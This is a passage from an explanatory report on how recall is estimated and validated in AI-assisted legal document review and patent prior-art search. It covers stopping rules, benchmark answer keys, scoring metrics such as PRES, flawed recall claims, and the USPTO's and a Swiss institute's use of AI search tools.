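A run of 50 irrelevant documents is weak evidence that few relevant ones remain. In the elusion example, 1% of the discarded documents were relevant. If the lawyers read them in random order, the next 50 would all be irrelevant 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), even though 880 relevant documents remained. The evidence can be even weaker in a real queue, which isn't in random order. The software ranks unfamiliar kinds of relevant document low, so a run of irrelevant documents may mean only that the lawyers have finished with the familiar kinds.

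Another rule is to estimate the number of relevant documents in advance and stop once the review has found that many. *When to stop reviewing*, a 2026 test of stopping rules in the screening program ASReview, gives an example in which researchers draw a random sample of 100 from 10,000 studies, find five relevant, and expect 500 in all. But the 95% interval for five out of 100 runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the true number could be from about 160 to 1,130. If it is 1,130, stopping at 500 gives recall of 44%. If it is 400, the review never reaches 500 and continues through all 10,000 studies.

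Many teams instead check a recall estimate after every batch and stop the first time it reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show with a simple example that this makes the estimate too high. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant and the target is 50% recall. The team secretly marks ten documents at random before the review and stops when reviewers have reached five of them, which gives an estimate of 50%. But the ten marked documents divide the collection into 11 stretches of equal average length, and the reviewers have covered only five of those stretches, so true recall averages 5/11, or about 45%.

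The bias is small with a large sample. With 100 marked documents, true recall averages 49.5%. But even an unbiased rule would fall short of the target about half the time.

Repeating the elusion test creates a similar problem. A team might stop reviewing, sample 300 discarded documents, and finish if none are relevant. If any are, the team uses the sample as training data, continues reviewing, and tests again. With an elusion rate of 1%, each test has a 5% chance of finding no relevant documents. If the rate stayed at 1%, the team would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. The rate should fall as the review continues, but the team is still more likely to stop on a lucky sample than an unlucky one.

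Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require a fresh sample after each change to the search. The team also has to plan the number of tests in advance to limit the total risk. If it allows five tests and wants at most a 5% chance that a pile with 1% elusion passes any of them, it can give each test a 1% risk. Each sample then needs 459 documents instead of 299.

### A valid stopping rule

Lewis and colleagues solve this by fixing the stopping point before the review begins. The team draws a random sample from the whole collection and labels it until it contains a chosen number of relevant documents. Different people carry out the main review without using those labels. They stop when they have found a set number of the sample's relevant documents. The table gives the numbers for 80% recall with 95% confidence.

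| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Documents to sample if 10% are relevant | Upper 95% limit on recall at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 140 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 300 | 98.8% |
| 50 | 45 | 500 | 96.0% |
| 158 | 135 | 1,580 | 89.8% |
| 457 | 380 | 4,570 | 86.0% |

The first row is easy to check. If the review had found less than 80% of all relevant documents, the chance that it had found all 14 in the sample would be less than 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13 documents, that limit would be 5.5%, which is slightly too high.

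A small sample takes little work to label but usually makes the main review longer, because the reviewers have to find every document in it, including the hardest one. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of a news collection in 805 batches. For one difficult topic, the unluckiest sample of 14 kept the review going until batch 759. For another topic, the most expensive of 100 simulated reviews cost 14 times as much with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30. They also note that exceeding the target can be unwelcome, since a party obliged to hand over 80% of its responsive documents may not want its opponent to have 90%.

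The small sample required the least reviewing for a very rare topic, on which only one document in about 400 was relevant, because finding each additional relevant document at random meant reviewing so many others. The rule can't be used in patent searching, because it needs 14 relevant documents in a random sample and there may be only five in the world.

*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) takes another approach. As Bron and colleagues describe it, reviewers follow the software's ranking until an early test suggests that the review may be nearly complete, then continue in random order. They stop when they have found so few relevant documents among these that recall below the target would be unlikely. Repeating the test throughout the review also gives it more chances to pass by luck.

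*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) proposes a method that needs no random sample. It adds up the probabilities of relevance that the software assigns to the unread documents. If 88,000 documents have an average probability of 1%, the estimate is 880 relevant documents still to find. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the probabilities. If the software gives the engineer's email about the Kestrel a probability of nearly zero, the email adds almost nothing to the estimate.

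Later work has questioned whether a recall target is the right goal. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) argues that rules with a statistical guarantee ignore the cost of meeting it. It develops earlier proposals to stop once the conclusion of a medical review is stable, whatever share of the studies the reviewers have found. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes stop because of cost, but says they should report the risk of missing studies.

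A clearance searcher could weigh costs in the same way. If reading another 100 patents costs $1,500 and finding a blocking patent in time is worth $500,000, the reading pays for itself when the chance of finding one is above 0.3%. Nobody can measure that chance accurately, but the searcher can consider whether it plausibly exceeds 0.3%.

### Errors in the human labels

All these calculations depend on the reviewers' labels being correct. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. If the lawyers in the elusion example recognise only three-quarters of the relevant documents in their sample, the 15 they found mean that the sample contains about 20. The estimated number of missed documents then rises from 880 to about 1,170, and estimated recall falls from 92% to 90%.

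Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for this by dividing the upper limit on elusion by the smallest share of relevant documents that the team can assume its reviewers recognise. If that share is three-quarters, the limit rises from 1.64% to 2.19%, and the bottom of the recall range falls from 88% to 84%. The team needs evidence for the share it assumes, such as a test on documents that experts have already labelled.

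Wrongly marking irrelevant documents as relevant also matters, because irrelevant documents are so common in a discard pile. If the lawyers make this mistake with one in 200 irrelevant documents, it accounts for about seven of the 15 they marked relevant, and the elusion rate looks about twice as high as it is. Among the documents that the review kept, the same mistake inflates the number of relevant documents found, so recall looks better than it is.

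Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers label the sample without knowing how the review classified each document. If the sample contains only discarded documents, the reviewers can tell how each one was classified, so it helps to mix in some that the review kept. The reviewers then recheck the documents where their labels differ from the review's, and record every label they change. As in the Mallinckrodt study, this second check can't catch a relevant document that both the reviewer and the software rejected.

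### Using one model to grade another

If the language model that did the original review also labels the sample of discarded documents, it will tend to reject the same documents for the same reasons, and the elusion rate will look close to zero. Using a model would make it affordable to check 50,000 discarded documents instead of 1,500, but the larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

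In the literature-screening study with GPT-5.4, the two runs each selected roughly 500 records and had about 454 in common. Using one run as the answer key for the other would therefore overstate recall, giving about 91% instead of 83%.

A model from another company is a better grader, but it may have been trained on much of the same text, and it can't use information that the file lacks. Lawyers can label part of the sample themselves to find out how often the grader is wrong. But with 1% elusion, 300 documents contain only about three relevant ones, far too few to estimate what share of relevant documents the grader misses. A better test would use a few hundred documents that people have already found relevant, including some that the original review missed.

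### Cameron's objection

In March 2026, Neil Cameron raised a broader objection after watching a mock court hearing on Relativity's aiR at Legalweek, an industry conference. Andrew Peck, who as a judge gave the first approval of technology-assisted review in 2012, presided and ruled that a language model's review was defensible because its recall and precision were good enough. In *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, Cameron (2026) argues that these figures measure retrieval and not interpretation, and he accuses the profession of treating generative AI's assessment of its own work as validation. The figures don't show whether the model's summaries are faithful, whether its reasons for withholding a document as privileged are correct, or whether it misjudged which witnesses matter.

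Ahmadia and colleagues disagree with Cameron but don't mention Cameron by name, though one of them, Cristin Traylor of Relativity, spoke at the hearing. They argue that a review is defensible if the lawyers can measure its results, whichever method produced them. If recall is 92% on a random sample that people labeled without seeing the model's answers, it is 92% whether the model understood the documents or matched words. Human reviewers have to pass the same test and aren't asked to prove that they understood what they read.

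This reply is convincing on the narrow question of how many responsive documents a review found. The remark about homework applies only when a model supplies the labels. Cameron's standard also depends on measured results, since he asks that language models prove at least as accurate and reliable as the earlier software had to be. He wants independent tests before lawyers rely on the tools, whereas Ahmadia and colleagues accept a check in each case.

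Recall counts every relevant document equally, so it doesn't show whether the 880 missed documents are a random assortment or include every email about the spring. Reading the 15 relevant documents in the sample gives some idea which, and Ahmadia and colleagues advise looking for such patterns. Recall also doesn't measure the quality of summaries or privilege decisions, which need their own checks. A good result in one case doesn't carry over to the next if the documents, the prompt or the model has changed.

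The reply also depends on a useful random sample. A patent searcher doesn't have one, so the tool's performance on other searches with known answers matters much more.

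## Benchmarks for patent search and what their scores show

A patent search benchmark consists of topics (usually patents or applications for which the tool must find prior art), a collection to search, and an answer key that lists the relevant documents for each topic.

Having experts judge millions of documents for every topic would be too expensive, so most benchmark builders take the correct answers from examiner citations, which makes very large tests affordable. *Citation-Driven Multi-View Training for Patent Embeddings* (2026) has 10,000 topics with an average of 6.6 relevant documents each. But those documents include later patents that cite the topic patent, which generally can't be prior art against it. A tool that scores well on this test is good at finding related patents, but not necessarily at finding patents that defeat a claim.

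A tool's score also depends on how the benchmark treats patent families. An inventor who files in five countries produces a family of five documents about one invention. If the answer key lists the European document and the tool returns the American one, a benchmark that matches document numbers counts a miss. *AI Prior Art Search* (2025) therefore scores families instead of single documents.

Scores also depend on the collection being searched. Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared 22 models but could use only about 40% of their patents as topics, because the citations of the rest led outside the collection or matched nothing in it. For PatEx-Bench, Wang and colleagues checked that the collection contained every cited document. Both steps make the comparison between tools fairer, but they also exclude the documents that a real search misses by looking in the wrong database.

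### Errors in the answer key

*Automating the search for a patent's prior art* (2019) compared examiners' citations with the judgments of a patent attorney. The attorney judged 86 of the cited documents irrelevant and 18 uncited ones relevant. Some of the irrelevant citations probably came from applicants, since US citation lists include documents that applicants submit. For one patent, the automated search found a relevant document that the examiner had missed. Another attorney might have judged some of these documents differently.

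An examiner may also stop before reaching the best document. Suppose an examiner searches for the mousetrap with a base, spring, bait cup and lid, and finds a trap with everything but the lid, then another with a hinged lid. Together they make the claim obvious, so the examiner cites both and stops.

A search tool then finds an old rat trap with all four parts. This is better prior art because it defeats the claim by itself, so the applicant can't argue that nobody would have combined two documents. But the answer key contains only the examiner's two citations. If neither is in the tool's first ten results, its recall at 10 is zero. A tool that returned both citations in its first ten results but missed the rat trap would score 100%.

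Measured recall can therefore be too low or too high. Suppose ten documents are relevant and the examiner cited four of them:

| Tool | Cited documents found | Uncited relevant documents found | Measured recall | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 40% |
| B | 1 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 25% | 60% |

The benchmark ranks tool A first, even though it is the worse tool. Tools trained on examiner citations are more likely to resemble tool A because they learn to find what examiners find. The benchmark's answer key is more reliable for comparing two similar tools than for estimating how much either one misses.

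A fuller answer key reduces the problem. *Test Collections for Patent-to-Patent Retrieval*, a paper about the NTCIR-4 research workshop, describes a Japanese benchmark for which experts ran their own searches, using any system they liked, and added the results to the patent office's citations. They also marked whether each patent could defeat the claim alone or only in combination with others. This takes far more work than copying citations, which is presumably why few benchmarks do it.

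### CLEF-IP and simple keyword systems

The best-known European benchmark is CLEF-IP, which began in 2009 as part of a yearly research competition. Its queries were granted patents, and the correct answers came from those patents' citations. *Multiple Retrieval Models and Regression Models for Prior Art Search* (2009), by a team that took part, points out that using granted patents made the task easier than an examiner's. An examiner starts with the original application, while the final claims of a granted patent already reflect the prior art the examiner found. The task was harder in other ways, since an examiner can consult another office's search report.

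According to Chikkamath and colleagues, simple systems did well in CLEF-IP. One, called "Keep It Simple and Straightforward", used light indexing based on each patent's sections and classification codes, and achieved substantial recall without complex language processing. More elaborate systems, with several indexes or machine learning, often ranked relevant documents higher but did not necessarily find more of them.

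Those systems predate today's embedding models, the best of which clearly beat BM25 in the comparison of 22 models. But a new tool's score still means little without the score of a good keyword search on the same test.

Researchers still use CLEF-IP. *Sparse Coverage* (2026) tested a new method on the 2013 edition, which uses claims as topics and has an answer key that identifies individual passages. The test collection contained only 17,323 documents. The first 100 results make up 0.6% of that collection but would make up 0.001% of 10 million patents, so recall at 100 in this test doesn't carry over to a full database.

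### The PRES score

Many search benchmarks use average precision, which rewards a tool mostly for its first few correct results. To compute it, the scorer takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counts zero for each one missed, and averages. Magdy and Jones (2010), in *PRES*, proposed a score for searches that need high recall. PRES stands for Patent Retrieval Evaluation Score, and it combines how many relevant documents a tool finds with how far down the list the user must read to reach them:

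PRES = 1 − (average rank − (n + 1)/2) / N

Here n is the number of relevant documents and N is the number of results the user is willing to read. Missed documents get ranks just beyond N. If there are four relevant documents and N is 100, one missed document gets rank 104, and three get ranks 102, 103 and 104. Scores range from 0 for a tool that finds none of the relevant documents to 1 for a tool that puts them all first.

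The table compares three tools on a topic with four relevant documents. Tool E's ranks come from an example in *New Method for Keyword Extraction for Patent Claims* (2024), and the other two tools' ranks are invented. The last column assumes that no more relevant documents appear between ranks 100 and 1,000.

| Tool | Ranks of the relevant documents | Recall at 100 | Average precision | PRES, N = 100 | PRES, N = 1,000 |
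|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, three missed | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 50, 51, 52, 53 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| E | 85, 87, 97, one missed | 75% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Tool C has by far the highest average precision, although it missed three of the four documents. PRES ranks tool D, which found all four, above tool C. But when N is 100, PRES also ranks tool C above tool E, which found three. Someone doing a clearance search who reads all 100 results would prefer tool E to tool C. PRES suits such a user only if the benchmark sets N well above the number of results the user can comfortably read, and benchmarks should report recall alongside it either way.

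### The USPTO's Kaggle contest

The US patent office recently ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for programming competitions. For each patent, an embedding model had picked 50 "nearest neighbours", and competitors had to write a Boolean query of at most 50 words and operators that returned the same 50. The scores therefore measured how well the queries reproduced the model's picks, which had little to do with finding prior art. They were based on average precision and ran up to 100. The top six teams all scored about 95 or more, and the winners scored 99.89.

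Chikkamath and colleagues studied how competitors kept their queries' word counts low. The software used spaces to count words, so competitors joined words with hyphens. One query with 17 words and operators counted as a single word.

The office had also published the neighbours of all 13.2 million patents in its file. Competitors could search the texts for combinations of words that occurred in only one target patent, then join about 25 of these short queries with OR. One of the short queries used two rare words and a classification code to pick out a single patent. Such a query retrieves the right document, but an examiner can't learn from it what the 50 patents have in common.

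The scoring also rewarded queries that avoided wrong results. The second-placed team reported that a query returning 25 correct patents and 25 wrong ones scored 50%, while one returning 25 correct patents and nothing else scored 84%. A query could therefore miss half of its targets and still score highly.

When Chikkamath and colleagues rebuilt the sixth-placed method, it scored 72.7 on their own sample, compared with about 95 in the contest. On Solr, a different search program, it scored only 15.0. They take this as a sign that the queries depended on the contest's software. The drop is probably exaggerated, though, because recall in all their Solr tests stops rising after exactly ten results, as it would if Solr had returned only ten, its default. Of the first ten results, 81% were correct on Solr and 99.9% on the contest's software.

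The task was to describe a known set of patents, so using the neighbours' texts wasn't exactly cheating. But the score of 99.89 doesn't measure performance in prior art search, where the searcher doesn't know in advance which patents are relevant. When Chikkamath and colleagues built queries using only the topic patent's words, they found at most 19% of the neighbours.

A more basic problem is that the benchmark used one model's choices as the answer key, and no examiner had judged whether any of the 50 neighbours was relevant. GTE-large, another well-regarded embedding model, found at most 31% of the same neighbours. It may be a worse model, or it may only measure similarity differently, and the benchmark can't show which.

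Chikkamath and colleagues make a similar criticism of MoZIP, a multilingual benchmark from 2024 that tests language models on intellectual property. Two of its three parts consist of questions about law and procedure. In the third, the model chooses the patent most similar to a given one from a short list. The model never has to write a query or search a collection, so MoZIP scores do not measure recall.

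MoZIP's short lists were built using BM25, an embedding model and shared classification codes, so the test partly measures agreement with those methods. A shared code is also a poor sign of relevance, since the door-hinge maker's spring patent could block the mousetrap even though it is in a different class. Chikkamath and colleagues still consider MoZIP useful for testing how well models understand the language of the field.

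### A claim of 100% recall

Ali, De Silva and Abas (2025), in *FullRecall*, report 100% recall and write that this "ensures that no relevant prior art is overlooked". Their method extracts key phrases from a patent. A person then turns the best ones into a query, and a language model ranks the results. They tested the method on five patents with 32 examiner citations in total.

For each patent, the researchers collected about 5,000 documents from the same technical classes and made sure the cited documents were among them. Queries with 12 phrases found 13 of the 32 citations, 14 phrases found 19, 15 found 30, and 16 found all 32. The researchers based the final result on 16 phrases, but a real searcher doesn't know the relevant documents in advance and so can't check which query length finds them all.

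The answer key also determined where the final lists ended. Each list contains between 895 and 1,660 documents and stops at the last cited one. Without the key, a user wouldn't know to read 1,660 documents instead of 500. Only three of the 32 citations were in the first 100 results. The key for the first patent also appears to include the patent itself, which the method ranked 174th.

Ali and colleagues compared their method, FullRecall, with an older one, HRR2, which found only five of the 32 citations. But HRR2's lists had between 140 and 193 documents, and FullRecall's lists also contain five of the citations when cut to the same lengths.

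Five test cases would be too few even without these problems. If a method finds every relevant document in all five searches, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would do so in at least 55% of similar searches (0.55⁵ is about 5%).

### Hit rate and recall in Patsnap's test

Patsnap's *PatentBench for Novelty Search* (2026) tested the company's own search agent and five general AI tools on 340 inventions. The answer key contains the X documents (those that can defeat a claim by themselves) that examiners at several patent offices cited. This makes it better than a key from a single examiner, since one office often finds documents that another missed.

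Patsnap's agent had a hit rate of 85%, meaning its top 100 results contained at least one X document for 85% of the inventions. Its recall was 37%, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the X documents. Claude Opus 4.8, searching the web, came second with a hit rate of 52% and recall of 12%.

The two figures for Patsnap's agent are consistent with each other. Suppose an invention has four X documents, as in the one example Patsnap shows, and a tool has an independent 37% chance of finding each. The tool would then have an 84% chance (1 − 0.63⁴) of finding at least one and about a 2% chance (0.37⁴) of finding all four.

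A hit rate is a sensible measure for a novelty search because one document can show that the invention isn't new. The searcher may still want others, since an X document may defeat only the broadest claim. The 15% of inventions without a hit are a more serious problem, because each had at least one X document, and a user who took the lack of a hit to mean that the invention was new would have been wrong.

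A clearance search that finds one blocking patent and misses three others counts as a hit, but the company can still lose the product after licensing the one it found. Clearance tools therefore need a stricter measure, the share of searches in which they find every blocking patent.

Patsnap's comparison also favours its own product, because that product has a patent database and the other tools had to search the web. In the company's later test, PatentAgentBench, Hu and colleagues gave general models access to a commercial patent search service. The best combination, GLM-5.3 running in OpenAI's Codex software, had a hit rate of 86% and recall of 42%, slightly better than Patsnap's agent had scored on a different set of inventions. But Claude Opus 5's best hit rate was still about 53%, so a better database doesn't always help.

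### A benchmark for clearance searches

A test of clearance searching needs products as the search topics, a collection limited to claims in force in the country of sale, and an answer key that lists the claims covering each product. Court judgments of infringement are the best evidence for such a key. The 2024 survey *Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain* found few studies of automated clearance searching.

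In *BERT based freedom to operate patent analysis*, Freunek and Bodmer (2021) trained a model to match patent descriptions with the claims of the same patents, then tested it on five inventions described by their patent abstracts. Matching a patent's description with its own claims is easier than a real clearance search, because the two usually share vocabulary, while a product description and another company's claims may not.

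Since October 2026, PatentAgentBench has included a clearance benchmark built on court judgments. Hu and colleagues took 60 cases from China, the United States and Europe in which a court had found infringement. The agent received the product's technical features and the country or region, and had to return the patents that might block the product. It passed a case only if it found every patent the court had held infringed and rated each one high risk.

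| Model and agent software | Cases passed | Average recall | Average recall, high-risk patents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 55.0% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Code | 55.0% | 75.4% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Code | 45.0% | 65.9% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, OpenClaw | 35.0% | 68.3% | 47.4% |

The best agents failed 45% of the cases. Most of the patents that Claude Opus 5 missed were ones its search didn't find, and few were ones whose risk it rated too low. GPT-5.6-Sol found slightly more patents in OpenClaw than in Claude Code but rated the risk of many of them too low. Average recall gives each case equal weight, but when Hu and colleagues pooled the patents from all the cases, recall for Claude Opus 5 fell to 65.6%, so it did worse on products that infringed several patents.

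A long list of results did not guarantee that a search had found the infringed patent. For a folding scooter, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code ranked the infringed patent first among 89 candidates. The same model in another program, Hermes, returned 100 candidates and rated 15 of them high risk, but missed the infringed patent.

Hu and colleagues also tested clearance for product designs, using 80 images. Of the 27 combinations of model and software, one passed a single case and the rest passed none. Hu and colleagues gave the agents a patent search service and told them to search with a written description instead of the image, so the test doesn't measure tools that compare images.

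The clearance test also has weaknesses. A judgment covers only the patents that an owner sued over, so the answer key leaves out any others that would also block the product. Courts describe products by the features in dispute, so the queries may match the claims more closely than an engineer's description would. Some models may also have been trained on the judgments. The published instructions require patents that are in force but don't specify a date, so an agent could lose marks for correctly leaving out a patent that has since expired.

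The pass rate also doesn't penalise false alarms. An agent could rate all 100 of its candidates high risk without lowering its pass rate, although a lawyer would then have to study every one. Adding products that a court found not to infringe would expose an agent that flags everything. Expert searches on each product could also find some of the blocking patents that nobody has taken to court.

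## How patent offices and professional searchers use the tools

Patent examiners search for prior art on thousands of new inventions every week, and they now use AI for part of this work. Their offices could therefore measure how much the tools miss in real searches, but they have published very little about it.

### Similarity Search

*USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025), an audit report by the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, describes two AI features in the search software that US patent examiners use. "More Like This Document", introduced in October 2021, lists documents similar to one the examiner has already found. "Similarity Search", introduced in September 2022, starts from the application and lists similar patent documents from the United States and abroad.

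Examiners can steer Similarity Search by picking classification codes and passages of text, according to the USPTO's announcement. An examiner with the mousetrap application could select only the sentences about the lid over the bait cup, so that the many pages about springs don't dominate the query. The USPTO's *New Artificial Intelligence Functionality in PE2E Search* (2022) states that each use goes into the search history in the application's file.

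While developing these features, the office had a small group of examiners run searches for about 700 applications with both a test version and the existing tools (USPTO, 2021). Comparing the two sets of results could have shown what each method missed. The office used the data to improve the features.

Examiners had run more than 1.3 million AI queries by September 2023, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That is between one and two queries a week for each of the roughly 9,000 examiners. GAO found that the USPTO tracked how often examiners used the tools but had not assessed whether examiners were finding better prior art. In the same month as the GAO report, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that the USPTO had no specific, measurable objectives for judging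 whether its AI search tool succeeded.

Six months later, the office made Similarity Search compulsory for every plant and utility application. Utility patents are the ordinary kind, covering how something works. *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025), a memo to all patent examiners, also required them to record that they had run the search.

### The ASAP! pilot

In October 2025, the USPTO also began sending AI search results to applicants. Under the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program, or ASAP!, an applicant could file a petition with a new application. If the office granted the petition, the software searched for prior art before an examiner began work, and the applicant received a list of up to ten documents, ranked by relevance.

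According to the USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), the search tool reads an application's classification codes, description, claims and abstract. It then looks for similar documents in databases that include US patents, published US applications and foreign patent documents. The notice doesn't mention journal articles or product manuals. The developers trained the tool on patent texts, classification codes, citations and people's ratings of similarity. They left out the names of applicants, inventors and owners because these might bias the results.

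An applicant may ignore the list of ten documents, or can respond by narrowing the claims before examination, asking for a postponement, or abandoning the application and getting some of the fees back. The examiner treats the documents like any others found in the office's files during a search, and has to cite one only when using it to reject a claim.

If neither the examiner nor the applicant formally cites a document from the list, it won't appear on the front page of the patent. Examiners won't necessarily consider it in a follow-on application either, according to the USPTO's page on the pilot. But the list stays in the application's file, which becomes public when the office publishes the application. Someone who later challenges the patent could discover that the tool had ranked a damaging document first and that nobody had acted on it.

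The ten documents that the USPTO's tool returns may include none of the relevant patents. In PatEx-Bench, the best vector search put 23% of the examiner-cited patents in its first ten results. If the USPTO's tool did equally well on an application with three relevant patents, and its misses were independent, it would miss all three 46% of the time (0.77³). An applicant who receives ten irrelevant documents therefore has little reason to conclude that the invention is new.

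It is not clear how much weight the tool gave to the claims. Borella (2026), writing on the blog Patent Docs, relays a report from a conference in San Diego where the USPTO's director, John Squires, announced a second version. The main improvement was apparently the ability to search the claims, which implied that the first version had used only the rest of the application. This report is second-hand, and according to the official notice, the tool does use the claims. Both accounts could be partly right, because a tool that uses the whole application may give the claims little weight if they are a small part of the text. For a mousetrap application with 20 pages on the spring and one sentence on the lid, it might list ten spring traps without lids.

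Few applicants took part. The office had planned to accept at least 1,600 applications. In March 2026, it doubled that goal and waived the petition fee ($450, according to Borella). IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026) reports that the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76 by April 16. The granted petitions amounted to less than 5% of the original goal. Some of the other 93 were probably still pending, because the office decides on a petition only after processing the application's paperwork. The USPTO (2026) extended the deadline from April 20 to June 1 to gather more information. The program has since closed, and the office doesn't appear to have published any results.

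The only public account of a list's quality seems to be an anonymous comment under the IPWatchdog article. The commenter, who claimed to be a patent attorney with a granted petition, called three of the ten documents "at best tangentially relevant" and the other seven far from relevant. The complaint is unverified, and people with a bad result are more likely to comment.

The USPTO planned to study how the lists affected applicants' decisions and whether it could send them out on a large scale. Its published plan doesn't mention comparing the lists with the prior art that examiners later found. Even 76 applications would allow a rough comparison, because at about three citations each they would yield about 230 citations. That is enough to estimate the share of citations that appeared on the lists to within about seven percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice because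 citations in the same application are related.

Such a comparison would make the tool look better than it is, though, because examiners could see its list before choosing what to cite. The office could avoid this by running the tool on applications that examiners finished before any AI features existed. This test would need no volunteers, but the office would have to keep those applications' citations out of the tool's training data.

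### Examiners' time and the backlog

An examiner has about 20 hours for an average application and spends 40 to 50% of that time searching. In most of GAO's six focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, participants said they often ran out of time before completing a thorough search. USPTO officials replied that extra time brings diminishing returns and that applicants are satisfied with the current quality.

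In a USPTO survey from early 2024, 46% of examiners were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the prior art search tools. That figure covers all the search software, including its frequent crashes, so it doesn't measure their opinion of AI. In surveys from 2023, examiners wrote that the AI tools prolonged examination and were not yet useful. The main AI tool at the time was More Like This Document, and the tools may have improved since.

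GAO also heard that the office often assigns applications to the wrong technical class. When such an application becomes a patent, later examiners who search the right class won't find it there. The ASAP! tool uses an application's classification codes as part of its AI search query, so a wrong code could also steer the search towards the wrong field.

The pressure on examiners has since increased. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reports a backlog of about 838,000 applications awaiting a first decision in January 2025. To cut it below 599,000, the office has required examiners to review more applications, reduced their training and expanded the use of AI search tools. The backlog had fallen to about 756,000 by August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11%.

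Examiners are also leaving faster, at 7.6% a year compared with 2.9% in 2020. GAO considers the office unlikely to reach its goal before 2031 unless more examiners stay. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the measures might not be sustainable, and people GAO interviewed warned that the measures could lower the quality of examination.

These measures matter more for missed documents in combination than separately. An examiner with less time has more reason to rely on a ranked list, and less training makes it harder to notice what the list is missing. The office plans to go further. In *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, Graham (2026) quotes the acting patent commissioner, Barry Schindler, as saying that agents could shorten the review process to one year. However, the best agent in PatEx-Bench used only about a third of the references that examiners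 had cited. Schindler was talking about speed, and a faster review is not necessarily a worse one.

### The European standard for stopping

In its *Guidelines for Examination*, the European Patent Office (EPO) aims for a thorough search but accepts that finding everything isn't always possible or worth the cost. Examiners should above all avoid missing a document that discloses everything in a claim. For less relevant documents, the office accepts lower recall because several of them often disclose much the same thing.

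The Guidelines also allow an examiner to stop searching when the chance of finding more relevant prior art has become very low relative to the effort, or when the documents already found clearly show that nothing in the application is new. The first rule resembles the cost comparison that a clearance searcher can make. The examiner has to estimate the chance of finding more, and a first page of similar-looking patents may make it seem lower than it is.

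Anyone can oppose a European patent within nine months of its grant, and an opponent with money at stake may search much longer than the examiner did. Sakari Arvela, a co-founder of the search company IPRally, has suggested training search tools on documents from these disputes instead of on ordinary search reports. These documents would also be useful for testing the tools, because a document that first appears in an opposition is often one the examiner missed.

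### The Swiss white paper

*AI and Patent Searches*, a 2026 white paper from the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property, gives the most detailed account of how professionals combine AI with other methods. It describes the work of ip-search, the institute's commercial search service. Its two authors have long experience, and one of them, Peter Bruns, used to be responsible for the EPO's search software. But ip-search sells searches by human experts, so it has an interest in the conclusion that clients still need them.

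The paper contains several figures that readers are likely to repeat, and most have little published evidence behind them.

| Statement | Basis given |
|---|---|
| AI finds about two thirds to three quarters of the relevant documents in a typical search | A 2024 review article, with no test data |
| About one in ten of the documents delivered by AI is relevant | None |
| Tools can change places in a quality ranking within weeks | Unpublished internal tests |
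| Using AI again later in a search adds 10 to 15% more relevant documents | Surveys of search professionals |
| A validity search can usefully continue for up to two weeks | The service's experience |

The review article is by Amna Ali and others, some of whom later claimed 100% recall for FullRecall. The white paper cites the review after saying that AI's performance continues to improve, so the review may not be the source of the range. The first two figures also can't be treated as the recall and precision of one tool, because the one-in-ten figure describes the long lists delivered by vendors who claim to find 95 to 100% of relevant documents.

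The white paper's range is higher than most of the test results described earlier. In PatEx-Bench, the best vector search put 46% of examiner-cited patents in its first 100 results, and Patsnap's agent found 37% of the X documents. These results depend on different answer keys and list lengths, so they don't contradict the white paper, but they give no reason to expect 75% from a typical tool.

Although the tools' rankings have sometimes reversed, the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property says that some market leaders have kept their places for long periods despite major technical changes. A buyer can therefore still learn something from a test that is a few months old, but cannot use it to determine which of two closely matched tools is better today.

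#### From AI queries to broad searches

A search at ip-search begins with a consent form in which the client decides which AI tools the searcher may use. Many of these tools run on a vendor's servers, and a client may not want to send an unpublished invention or product plan there.

Administrative staff run a standard set of AI queries before the expert starts. The service introduced this step because searchers tend to choose the tools they know best. The expert receives the results in a standard format and may pass one tool's results to another for ranking. Citation chasing follows and still turns up further relevant documents.

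The expert can also leave out the feature that makes the invention new and search for the problem it solves. For the mousetrap with a lid over its bait cup, the query would omit "lid" and "cup" and describe bait that dries out or a child who touches it. This could find a patent that solves the same problem with a "closure" over a "lure receptacle". Standard AI queries are unlikely to take this approach, because they usually start from the text of the invention.

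The expert can also search with only a few very general terms, which returns far too many documents to read, then rank the results with a BM25-type formula and read a sample. According to the white paper, even a limited sample regularly contains relevant documents that all the earlier steps missed, often from another industry. If an AI search for a brake finds only car patents, a broad search may lead to aircraft brakes. Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured this gap between technical classes.

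For some subjects, the expert also searches scientific databases and technical standards with Boolean queries, because copyright keeps much of this material out of AI tools.

These methods are sensible, but the white paper doesn't report how many documents each one adds or how long it takes. It also predicts that AI patent search is approaching a plateau, which seems inconsistent with its observations that performance keeps improving and that tools can overtake each other within weeks.

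#### Checking tools against delivered documents

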